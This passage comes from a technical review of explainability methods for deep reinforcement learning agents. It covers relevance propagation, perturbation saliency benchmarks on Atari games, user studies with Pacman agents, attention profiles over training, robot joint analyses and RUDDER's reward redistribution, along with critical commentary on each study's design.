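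The maps changed as more layers were randomized, so they depended on what the network had learned. But they depended too little on the fully connected layers, and Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps do not distinguish one action from another. SSIM stayed fairly high throughout, which the researchers attribute to the large areas of zero relevance that all the maps share.

The design of the argmax rule helps to explain this result. Its route through the convolutional layers depends on their activations and weights, and randomising the fully connected layers changes neither. The route down from any neuron in the last convolutional layer is also the same whichever action one explains. The action can only affect how much relevance enters each route, and the z⁺-rule in the fully connected layers tends to even out these differences, as the rank-one result predicts.

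For the input (2, 1), both hidden neurons in the small network send all their relevance to x₁. The map for y is (5, 0) and the map for the rival output y′ = 4·h₁ is (4, 0), so the two are identical after rescaling. Starting from the difference y − y′ does not help, because the z⁺-rule in the upper layer sends all the relevance through h₂ to x₁. The resulting map, (1, 0), hides the role of x₂, which appears in the basic rule's map, (−2, 3).

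Huber and colleagues note that maps that distinguish between classes often have other drawbacks, such as noise. But if a map of an agent's decision does not depend on which action the agent chose, it leaves out most of what a viewer wants to know and probably explains only the value of the state.

### Explaining the state or explaining the move

Explaining an agent's decision can thus mean explaining why the network predicts a high reward from this state, or why it rates one action above the others. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022, first released in 2021), Huber, Limmer and André measured how well different methods do each. They trained DQNs on Pacman, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and compared five methods that alter the screen and observe the output.

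| Method | How it alters the screen | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers a small square with one colour | Change in the action's Q-value |
| Noise sensitivity, from Greydanus and colleagues | Blurs a small circle | Change in all the Q-values together |
| RISE | Hides random parts of the screen many times | Average Q-value when a pixel is visible |
| LIME | Blacks out combinations of image segments | Weight of each segment in a simple model of the Q-value |
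| SARFA | Blurs or covers a small circle | Change in the action's softmax share, adjusted for changes among the other actions |

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10.2 and 10.0, and hiding an object lowers them to 5.2 and 5.0. Occlusion marks the object as important because each Q-value falls by 5. SARFA gives it a relevance of zero because the softmax shares stay at about 0.55 and 0.45. Both results are correct, since occlusion measures the change in an action's Q-value, while SARFA's score depends on whether the action's softmax share changes.

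To test the maps, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with the most relevant. A good map should make the output rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured the Q-value to test for the value of the state, and the Q-value minus the average over all actions to test for the value of the action. The table gives both areas, Q-value first, for 1,000 states per game on screens covered in black. LIME's results use SLIC, one of three ways of dividing the screen into segments.

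| Method | Pacman | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
| SARFA | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
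| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA was best for the worth of the action in every game but Breakout. Occlusion was best for the worth of the state in Pacman and Frostbite, but LIME did better in the other two games. Huber and colleagues nevertheless name occlusion as the best method for the worth of the state. The score displayed in Pacman is a good guide to the worth of the state, but a player doesn't need it to choose an action. All the other methods frequently highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected did.

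The results depended heavily on how the researchers covered the screen. When they used random noise instead of black, most methods did about as well as random maps or worse. When occlusion covered patches with grey instead of black, its result on Pacman improved from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, below that of a random map. Even methods that blur the screen to avoid choosing a colour had this problem. A method evidently does well when the test alters the screen much as the method does.

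The size of some results also raises doubts. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the complete screen, so the curves all end at 1. An average area of 3.08 under these curves suggests that partly covered screens often had much higher Q-values than complete ones. Huber and colleagues report that their agents sometimes gave even a fully covered screen a higher Q-value than the original. A map may therefore score well because it produces unusual screens whose Q-values the network overestimates.

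They also ran the randomisation test on the five methods. Noise sensitivity depended little on the output layer's weights when they measured all the Q-values, but depended much more on them when they measured only the chosen action's. The benchmark does not include LRP, so it can't show how the argmax rule compares with these methods. Its distinction between the two questions still applies to LRP, because LRP's backward pass also starts from a Q-value.

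### Showing the maps to people

A map that reflects the network may still be useless to the person looking at it. In 2021, Huber and colleagues tested argmax maps on 133 people recruited online. They first trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. The regular agent received the ordinary game points. The power-pill agent was rewarded only for eating power pills, which let Pacman eat the ghosts for a short time. The third agent received the ordinary points but lost an extra 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

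Participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some saw clips from random moments in a recording of 10,000 steps, and others saw clips chosen by the program HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied situations in which the choice of action matters most. About half the participants in each condition also saw the LRP map in green on top of the game, making four groups of 33 or 34 people. The researchers hid the score because it would have revealed how well an agent was doing.

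The program usually rates a situation by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. This worked poorly with the nine actions in Pacman, because some of them overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and an agent that rarely tries an action may give it an arbitrarily low value. Huber and colleagues instead used the gap between the two highest Q-values. But two interchangeable actions can make this gap small even at a critical moment.

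In the strategy-description task, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to an agent and described its strategy in their own words. In the agent-comparison task, they saw two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the one with the higher score. This measures whether people trust the better-scoring agent without asking them how much they trust it. The researchers excluded 5 people from the first task and 11 from the second because they had not watched enough of the videos.

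| Result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct agent comparisons | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the description task, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Guessing would give 50% in the comparisons. The next table gives the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the clips or maps had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

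| Effect tested | Choosing objects | Comparing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting clips, without maps | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Selecting clips, with maps | 0.00003 | 0.180 |
| Adding maps to random clips | 0.965 | 0.062 |
| Adding maps to selected clips | 0.514 | 0.307 |

Selecting the clips clearly helped. It also made people more satisfied in the description task (p = 0.021 without maps and p = 0.035 with them). The maps did not significantly improve results in either task and had no noticeable effect on satisfaction.

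With random clips, the maps may have done harm. People who saw them scored 0.73 for choosing objects, about half the score of those who did not. The p-value of 0.965 does not rule out harm, because it comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A one-sided test for harm would have given a p-value of roughly 0.04. But nobody had predicted harm, and one such result among many comparisons could easily be chance.

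Huber and colleagues see some promise in the written descriptions. With selected clips, adding maps raised the descriptions' average score from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). They point to an earlier study by other researchers that found a similar effect of saliency maps (p = 0.086). But the improvement in their own study came mainly from participants who wrote that the agent focused on the area around Pacman. The scoring counted this as correct for all three agents, and the green maps marked that area. The higher score therefore shows that people could read the maps, but not that they understood the strategy better.

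The scoring of the objects has a similar limitation. Two of the researchers decided in advance which objects mattered to each agent, based partly on its rewards. But an agent trained to eat power pills might choose its moves by looking at something else. A faithful map would then lead people to an answer that the researchers counted as wrong.

Participants' comments suggest why the maps helped so little. Fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green highlighting, and some people found it hard to follow in a moving picture. In pilot tests, some participants thought an agent with widely scattered relevance was better because it took more into account, while the researchers saw the scatter as a sign that the agent had not yet learned what mattered. Huber and colleagues also suggest that the results may have been weak because the maps could not show why the agent chose one direction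 over another.

People with training in AI may benefit more from such maps. Those who saw maps got an average of 2.25 of the three comparisons right with random clips and 2.5 with selected clips, while those who saw selected clips without maps got 1.6. Each group had only four or five members, so the difference is at most a reason to run a larger study.

### Reward bars and altered screens

Huber's group then tried two other kinds of explanation, again with Pacman agents trained on different rewards. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reports all three studies.

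The second study used reward decomposition, which divides the Q-value by kind of future reward, whereas LRP divides it by pixel. A Q-value of 10.2 might consist of 7 from ordinary pills, 4 from ghosts and −0.8 from the risk of dying. The network learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward, so the programmer has to build the method in before training. The 159 participants had to work out which rewards each agent preferred. Those who saw the estimates as a bar chart did much better than those who saw only clips, whether random or selected (p < 0.001 in both cases). Without the bars, selected clips again helped more than random ones (p = 0.002), but with the bars, the way the researchers had chosen the situations made no significant difference overall.

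These results don't show that reward decomposition is a better explanation than LRP in general. The task was about preferences between rewards, which is almost exactly what the bars displayed. People also saw the bars beside still images and could take their time studying them, whereas the LRP maps in the first study were shown on video. Huber acknowledges both points.

The third study tested counterfactual screens, which are game screens altered so that the agent would choose a different action. All participants saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group saw only these, a second also saw altered screens from an existing method, and a third also saw altered screens from a new method by Huber and others. The 81 participants who remained after exclusions had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents and choose between agents for particular goals.

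| Group | Participants | Agents understood, out of 3 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected situations only | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| With the existing method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| With the new method | 23 | 1.65 | – |

The new method did better than the selected situations alone (p = 0.001) and the existing method (p = 0.038), which is more than the LRP maps had achieved. Part of the difference might come from the exclusions, though. The researchers removed people who never looked at the altered screens, but they could not apply this test to the group that had no such screens. The new method's group lost 7 of its 30 members and the group without altered screens lost none, so the new method's group may have ended up with more careful participants.

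The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose between agents, even though some understood the agents better. Huber suggests that the choice also requires knowing the game. People often assume that a Pacman agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts. People who saw the existing method's altered screens were less satisfied than those who saw none (p = 0.004), although they understood the agents slightly better. Some complained about visual flaws in the pictures. Similarly, in the CRP user study described earlier, the explanation that led to the most correct answers was rated least clear.

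Comparing the three studies, Huber concludes that explanations built into an agent are preferable, where possible, to those computed afterwards, such as LRP maps and altered screens. The studies are a weak basis for this ranking because they used different agents, questions and scoring, and no experiment showed people both LRP maps and reward bars. The evidence for selecting situations is stronger. In both studies that compared selected with random clips, people understood the agents better when they saw the selected ones.

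## Relevance through training, across sensors and over time

A relevance map covers one moment of one game, and the maps in Huber's user study did little to help the people who saw them. Researchers can also add up each object's relevance across many maps and compare groups of agents by the totals. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, applies this idea to video games and to a simulated human arm. It calls the result an attention profile, which is a set of relevance shares, one for each object or sensor.

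### How the profile is computed

The calculation turns on the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in the game agents. For each input, the program does the following:

1. It passes relevance from the outputs back to this layer and keeps the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of it.
2. It starts a new backward pass from each of these neurons, with a relevance of 1, and continues to the input.
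3. It adds up the relevance that lands on each object, such as the ball or the paddle.
4. It multiplies each neuron's result by the relevance that the neuron received in step 1, and adds up the products.

The profile is the average over 50 inputs:

h(o) = (1/50) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x)

R_k(x) is the relevance of neuron k for input x, and R_o^(k)(x) is the part of that neuron's own map that falls on object o.

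In the small network, h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 2 and 3 for the input (2, 1). Under the z⁺-rule, a relevance of 1 at h₁ goes entirely to x₁, and a relevance of 1 at h₂ splits into 0.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂. Weighting these shares by the relevances of h₁ and h₂ gives 2·1 + 3·0.67 = 4 for x₁ and 3·0.33 = 1 for x₂, which is the ordinary z⁺-map. The procedure therefore gives the same totals as one backward pass, apart from the neurons it drops.

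The separate maps are useful for studying individual neurons, much as in concept relevance propagation. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), a forerunner of the larger study, recorded which objects appeared together in one neuron's map. In trained Pong agents, the common patterns were the ball or balls, either alone or with one of the two paddles. A neuron that responds to both a ball and a paddle might encode the distance between them, but the profile can't show this because distances and speeds have no pixels.

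For the games, the researchers used the w²-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule elsewhere. They took the 50 inputs from 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents and gave the same inputs to every agent at every stage of training, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with their Breakout frames. Each input had to show every object with no overlaps, which excluded the moment when a ball touches a paddle.

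Programs did the labelling, using the game's memory, the colours on the screen or the simulator's own records, but a person still had to decide which objects to count. Step 3 also does not correct for area, unlike the relative relevance in the 2019 Breakout study, so comparing the bricks' share between two agents is safer than comparing bricks with balls.

### Four learning algorithms on Atari games

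The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values, but QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. The other two, A2C and PPO, learn a policy directly, along with an estimate of the state's value. All the networks had the same hidden layers.

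Early in Breakout training, relevance moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the agent's paddle under every algorithm, before the scores improved noticeably. The algorithms diverged later:

| Algorithm | Relevance on the bricks | Final score | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | almost none |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | almost none |
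| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | near-complete failure |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | near-complete failure |

The last column rests on the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

An agent whose reward fell from 400 to 40 would have a Δr of −0.9. Δr approached −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any algorithm. Without this control, the two Q-learning agents might have seemed vulnerable to any large change in the picture.

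QR-DQN is the most informative case because its weakness showed in the bricks' share of relevance but not in its score, which was as good as those of A2C and PPO. Few of the claims about Atari agents that Atrey and colleagues collected were supported by a similar test.

The large share of relevance on the bricks may simply reflect DQN's type of output. A Q-value estimates future reward, which depends a good deal on the bricks still standing, whereas the action scores of A2C and PPO only have to rank the moves. However, the researchers also varied the size of DQN's replay memory, which doesn't change the type of output, from 100 to 1 million past situations, and trained three agents for each size. The bricks' share rose from about 25% with small memories to about 60% with large ones. Among DQNs with similar scores, those with smaller memories coped better with the new colours.

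The researchers suggest that a large memory lets the network train repeatedly on rare but informative arrangements of bricks. Memory size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its dependence on the bricks.

Profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. The researchers tested this with ANOSIM, which ranks the distances between all pairs of profiles and checks whether pairs from the same group lie closer together. Its R statistic is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. R ranged from 0.80 for Pong to 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. The p-value was 0.01 for every game, the lowest possible because the test compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones. The groups also differed in settings such as the discount factor, so the separation cannot be attributed to the learning rule alone.

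To check that LRP was not responsible for the pattern, the researchers repeated the Breakout and Space Invaders measurements on five agents per algorithm with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input) and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks under all three methods. But an exact share such as 60% depends on the method as well as the agent. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did.

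### Two balls and three reward schemes

For a more controlled experiment, the researchers wrote their own Pong in three versions. The baseline has one ball. In the distractor version, a second ball bounces around but never brings a reward. In the dual version, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses. In all three versions, the first ball works as in ordinary Pong, where a side scores only when its opponent misses the ball.

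Among 50 A2C agents trained on each version, those in the distractor version had more relevance on the first ball, and those in the dual version had more on the second. ANOSIM showed almost complete separation between the two groups (R = 0.97, p = 0.01). The second ball may have had more relevance in the dual version because it gives a reward on contact, while the first gives one only once the opponent misses. The second ball kept some relevance even in the distractor version, where it gives no reward.

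Both papers tested what this meant for play by making the agent choose between two balls. The balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the paddle is long, so the agent can hit only one. In 100 such trials for each of 20 agents per version, agents more often hit the ball that had more relevance. Distractor agents sometimes went for the worthless ball, even though this meant letting the other one through. The researchers also trained 20 agents per version with the balls' colours swapped, and these agents' preferences still followed the balls' roles rather than their colours.

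*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats the distractor result as an unintended strategy that arose from the reward's design. The networks could equally have failed to tell the balls apart. The balls differ only in shade after the program converts the screen to grey, and the networks hardly distinguished them early in training. The profile and the forced choice are both consistent with either explanation.

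Relevance developed in the same order in all three versions, with ten agents tracked in each. It lay first on the displayed scores, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late on the agent's own paddle. The shift to the agent's own paddle coincided with better play, as Beylier and colleagues had observed in 2024. The opponent in this game always moves to the height of the first ball, so the relevance on its paddle may reflect the same shortcut that Blüml and colleagues described in ordinary Pong. Hiding the opponent's paddle from these agents would show whether it does.

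Doubling the size of the ball exposed a bias in the measurement. The larger ball received a higher share of the relevance even before training, when the network had learned nothing. When the researchers instead sped up the ball, leaving its appearance unchanged, the agent's own paddle gained relevance during training until it had more than the opponent's. This change is more likely to reflect a real adaptation, since a faster ball leaves less room for error. Each condition had only three agents.

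The other saliency methods showed the same preference for one ball over the other, though less sharply than LRP. They put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. They also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score, perhaps because saliency from a paddle near the top of the screen spilled onto it.

### A simulated arm with vision and joint sensors

The third set of experiments uses a simulated arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The network receives camera images and proprioception, which here means numbers describing the arm's own position and movement, such as joint angles and velocities. PPO agents learned two tasks. In one, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. In the other, it uses a joystick to park a toy car.

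The network outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each muscle, and zero means that the muscle's activation should not change. Conservation makes sense here, unlike for most class scores, because zero has a meaning. Since activations in this network can be negative, the researchers used the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and again used the w²-rule in the first layer.

In the parking task, relevance on the joint sensors rose while the agents were learning to reach the joystick, then shifted towards vision when the reward began to depend on the car's position. In the button task, relevance on vision also grew over time, but the joint sensors kept the larger share. These results come from three agents per task according to the paper's text, but ten according to a figure caption.

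The researchers suspected that the button-pressing agents hardly needed to look at the buttons. The buttons never moved, so an agent could read the colour on the display and then reach for a memorised position. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, these agents had significantly more relevance on the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations). The paper calls the test paired, but the numbers match an unpaired test, which is appropriate for separately trained agents. Gradients differed in the same direction, but the paper reports only that p was above 0.01.

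This supports the idea that fixed buttons encourage an agent to rely on memory. It is weaker evidence that the original agents had overfitted, because the researchers do not report testing agents trained with fixed buttons on moved ones, which would have been the equivalent of recolouring the bricks. The two groups also differed greatly in skill, with average scores of 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons and −4.5 for those with moving buttons. The higher relevance on the buttons was therefore found in agents that were still doing badly.

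Comparisons between sensors also depend on the units of measurement, because the w²-rule distributes relevance using only the squared weights. If a program recorded a joint angle in degrees instead of radians, the numbers would be 57 times as large, and a network computing the same function would need weights 57 times smaller for that angle. Relative to the other sensors, the angle would then receive about 3,300 times less relevance from each neuron. Units matter less for the finding that velocities gained relevance during training while accelerations lost it, because each sensor is compared with itself.

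The profile also depends on how finely the image is divided. In the car task, the researchers labelled the same scenes at four levels of detail, from four whole objects to every geometric part, and then introduced errors into the labels. With coarse labels, the profile changed most when an object was missing. With the finest labels, it was more sensitive to mislabelled parts, but the researchers advise caution at this level because the maps may be too blurred to resolve such small parts.

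### Joints of a running robot

In *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains*, Taghian, Miwa and colleagues (2024) applied LRP to simulated robots whose only input is a short list of positions and velocities. HalfCheetah runs on a front and a back leg, and Walker2D walks on two legs. Each has six motors and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The lead author's thesis, *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022), describes the method and its tests in detail.

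The method represents a robot as a graph, with body parts as nodes and joints as edges. Each edge holds its joint's current position and velocity. A graph network updates every joint, then every body part from the joints attached to it, and finally a summary of the whole robot. It then computes the six motor torques from this summary. Because the calculation follows the robot's structure, relevance can pass back from a torque to a particular joint.

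Taghian Jazi trained ten agents per robot and explained each torque separately, setting the other five to zero at the start of the backward pass. The results, averaged over 20 episodes per agent, form a table with a row for each motor and a column for each part of the robot. For HalfCheetah's front shin motor, for example, the neighbouring front thigh received some of the relevance. The column averages served as scores for the sensors and the row averages as scores for the motors.

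To test the scores, Taghian Jazi trained new agents with one part disturbed, either by hiding its readings or blocking its motor. If the scores were right, disturbing a high-scoring part should have hurt performance more than disturbing a low-scoring one.

| Robot and disturbance | Highest scores | Result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, readings hidden | Torso, back thigh | Largest drops in performance | Front foot scored higher than its effect justified |
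| HalfCheetah, motor blocked | Back thigh, then back shin, back foot and front thigh | Largest drop for the back thigh | Order among the next three only roughly right |
| Walker2D, readings hidden | Torso, far ahead of the rest | Agents could not learn to walk | Left leg scored low, but hiding it hurt |
| Walker2D, motor blocked | Both feet | Large drops | Left thigh scored high, but blocking it improved performance |

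The scores identified the most important part in each test, but an engineer would probably have named the torso without LRP. The torso's entry contains six numbers (three positions and three velocities), while each joint has two. Hiding the torso therefore removes a third of what the robot senses, including the forward speed that the reward depends on.

The left thigh is the more instructive result. Taghian Jazi concludes that LRP fails for joints that are redundant or behave unexpectedly, but the way the motor scores were calculated may be part of the problem. Because torques differ in range, the thesis rescales each row of the table before averaging it. Suppose three parts have relevances of 4, 0 and 0 for one motor's torque, and 1, 1 and 1 for another's. Dividing each row by its largest value gives averages of 0.33 and 1, so the second motor looks three times as important although its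 total relevance is smaller. Such a score measures how widely a motor's relevance is spread, not how much the robot needs the motor. Leaving out the rescaling would not help much, since conservation would then make each row's total roughly equal to the torque itself.

The sign of the relevance values is another possible source of error. A leg that swings back and forth needs torques in both directions, and LRP starts from a negative number when the torque is negative. If a joint's relevance is 0.4 at one step and −0.4 at the next, the average is zero, however much the network relied on that joint. The thesis does not mention taking absolute values before averaging.

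The test also doesn't directly measure what LRP is meant to explain, which is how the original policy used its inputs. The new agents learned from scratch without the sensor or motor, and they used ordinary fully connected networks, which Taghian Jazi chose to show that the scores did not depend on the architecture. Without the front shin readings, HalfCheetah's performance fell sharply early in training but later recovered as the robot learned another way to run. That recovery is little evidence of whether the original policy used those readings. Hiding them from the trained agent for a few steps would have tested the explanation more directly.

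Retraining is the right test for planning repairs, however, because an operator wants to know whether a robot can learn to work despite damage. Taghian and colleagues present the method partly as a way to reason about how an agent recovers from faults.

### Spreading a reward over the steps that led to it

All the work described so far uses LRP to explain an agent to a person. *RUDDER* uses the same kind of calculation to train the agent, in order to address the problem of delayed rewards. In the Atari game Bowling, for example, the reward arrives at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after the first action that matters.

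Ordinary Q-learning passes a delayed reward back slowly, and the first correction to a step's estimate shrinks exponentially with the delay between that step and the reward. If the reward is 10, all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the last step's estimate first rises to 1. In the next episode, the estimate for the step before it rises by 0.1, and an episode later the estimate for the step before that rises by 0.01.

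RUDDER trains a second network, an LSTM, to read the whole sequence of states and actions and predict the episode's total reward, the return. Contribution analysis, which can be LRP, then divides the prediction g among the time steps in shares h_t. The agent receives a new reward at each step in proportion to its share, where G is the actual return:

r_(t+1) = G · h_t / g

The new rewards add up to G, as the old ones did, so a policy that was best under the original rewards is still best. A poor division of G can slow learning but should not change its goal. LRP maps of images have no similar safeguard against a poor division of relevance.

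RUDDER feeds the LSTM the differences between successive states, so that an event is visible mainly when it happens. The final state often contains enough information to predict the return by itself, for example if the screen shows what the agent has collected. An LSTM given the full states could then ignore everything earlier, and the whole reward would stay at the end. For Atari games, the input is the pixel differences between frames, plus the current frame so that still objects remain visible.

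In an example episode of three steps, the agent picks up a key, waits, and then either opens a door for a reward of 10 or walks past it for nothing. Agents with the key open the door 60% of the time. One way to divide the return among the steps is to have the LSTM predict it after every step and credit each step with the change in the prediction. The prediction is 6 after the agent picks up the key, still 6 after it waits, and 10 or 0 at the end.

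A network that predicts the return only at the end could compute it as ReLU(10·key + 10·door − 10), where each input is 1 if the event happened. If both events happened, the output is 10, and LRP with the bias left out of the denominator divides it equally between the key and the door.

| Outcome and method | Key | Wait | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened, change in prediction | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
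| Door missed, change in prediction | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Door opened, LRP | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Door missed, LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods move credit earlier, to the key. With changes in the prediction, the key always gets 6, because the credit depends only on what has happened up to that point. With LRP, it gets 5 or 0 depending on what the agent does two steps later, so the agent receives a noisier signal about an action that was equally good in both cases.

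An earlier version of *RUDDER* used LRP on a small artificial task and integrated gradients on Atari games. The later version favors differences between predictions, partly because of noise, according to its appendix. With differences, all the randomness ends up in a correction at the end of the episode, which makes up for the prediction's error. Integrated gradients can increase the randomness beyond that of the original task, and LRP adds some of its own because the relevance it assigns depends on the future.

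Differences between predictions are useful only if the LSTM predicts well at every step, which requires extra training. If its intermediate predictions are unreliable, LRP and integrated gradients can still be used, since they need only the final prediction.

The artificial task shows that LRP can divide a delayed return in a way that helps an agent learn. At each step, the agent chooses whether to charge or discharge a device. Discharging it when empty earns 1 immediately. Discharging it when full earns 10, but the agent receives the sum of these larger rewards only at the end. Q-learning needed far fewer observations when LRP redistributed the return than it did without redistribution, and this advantage grew exponentially with the length of the delay. The task has only two states, so it is much simpler than a video game.

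On Atari, the earlier version with integrated gradients averaged 108.55 points in Bowling after 12 million frames, while the best of eight other agents reached 77.3 after 200 million. In Venture it scored 1,147, more than all the others except one that trained on 22.8 billion frames and scored 1,813. The researchers chose both games for their long delays. The agents also used a new exploration strategy and a special memory for surprising episodes, so the scores cannot be attributed to redistribution alone.

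Poupart and colleagues suggest dividing credit among agents instead of time steps. When several agents earn a joint reward, Shapley values can in theory determine each one's contribution, but they take a lot of computation, and LRP with specially designed rules might be a substitute that takes less. They also propose using LRP or concept relevance propagation to find out which learned concepts a reward influences. They report no experiments for either proposal. The first would also face LRP's difficulty with products, since conservation does not determine how to divide credit between two agents that succeed only together.
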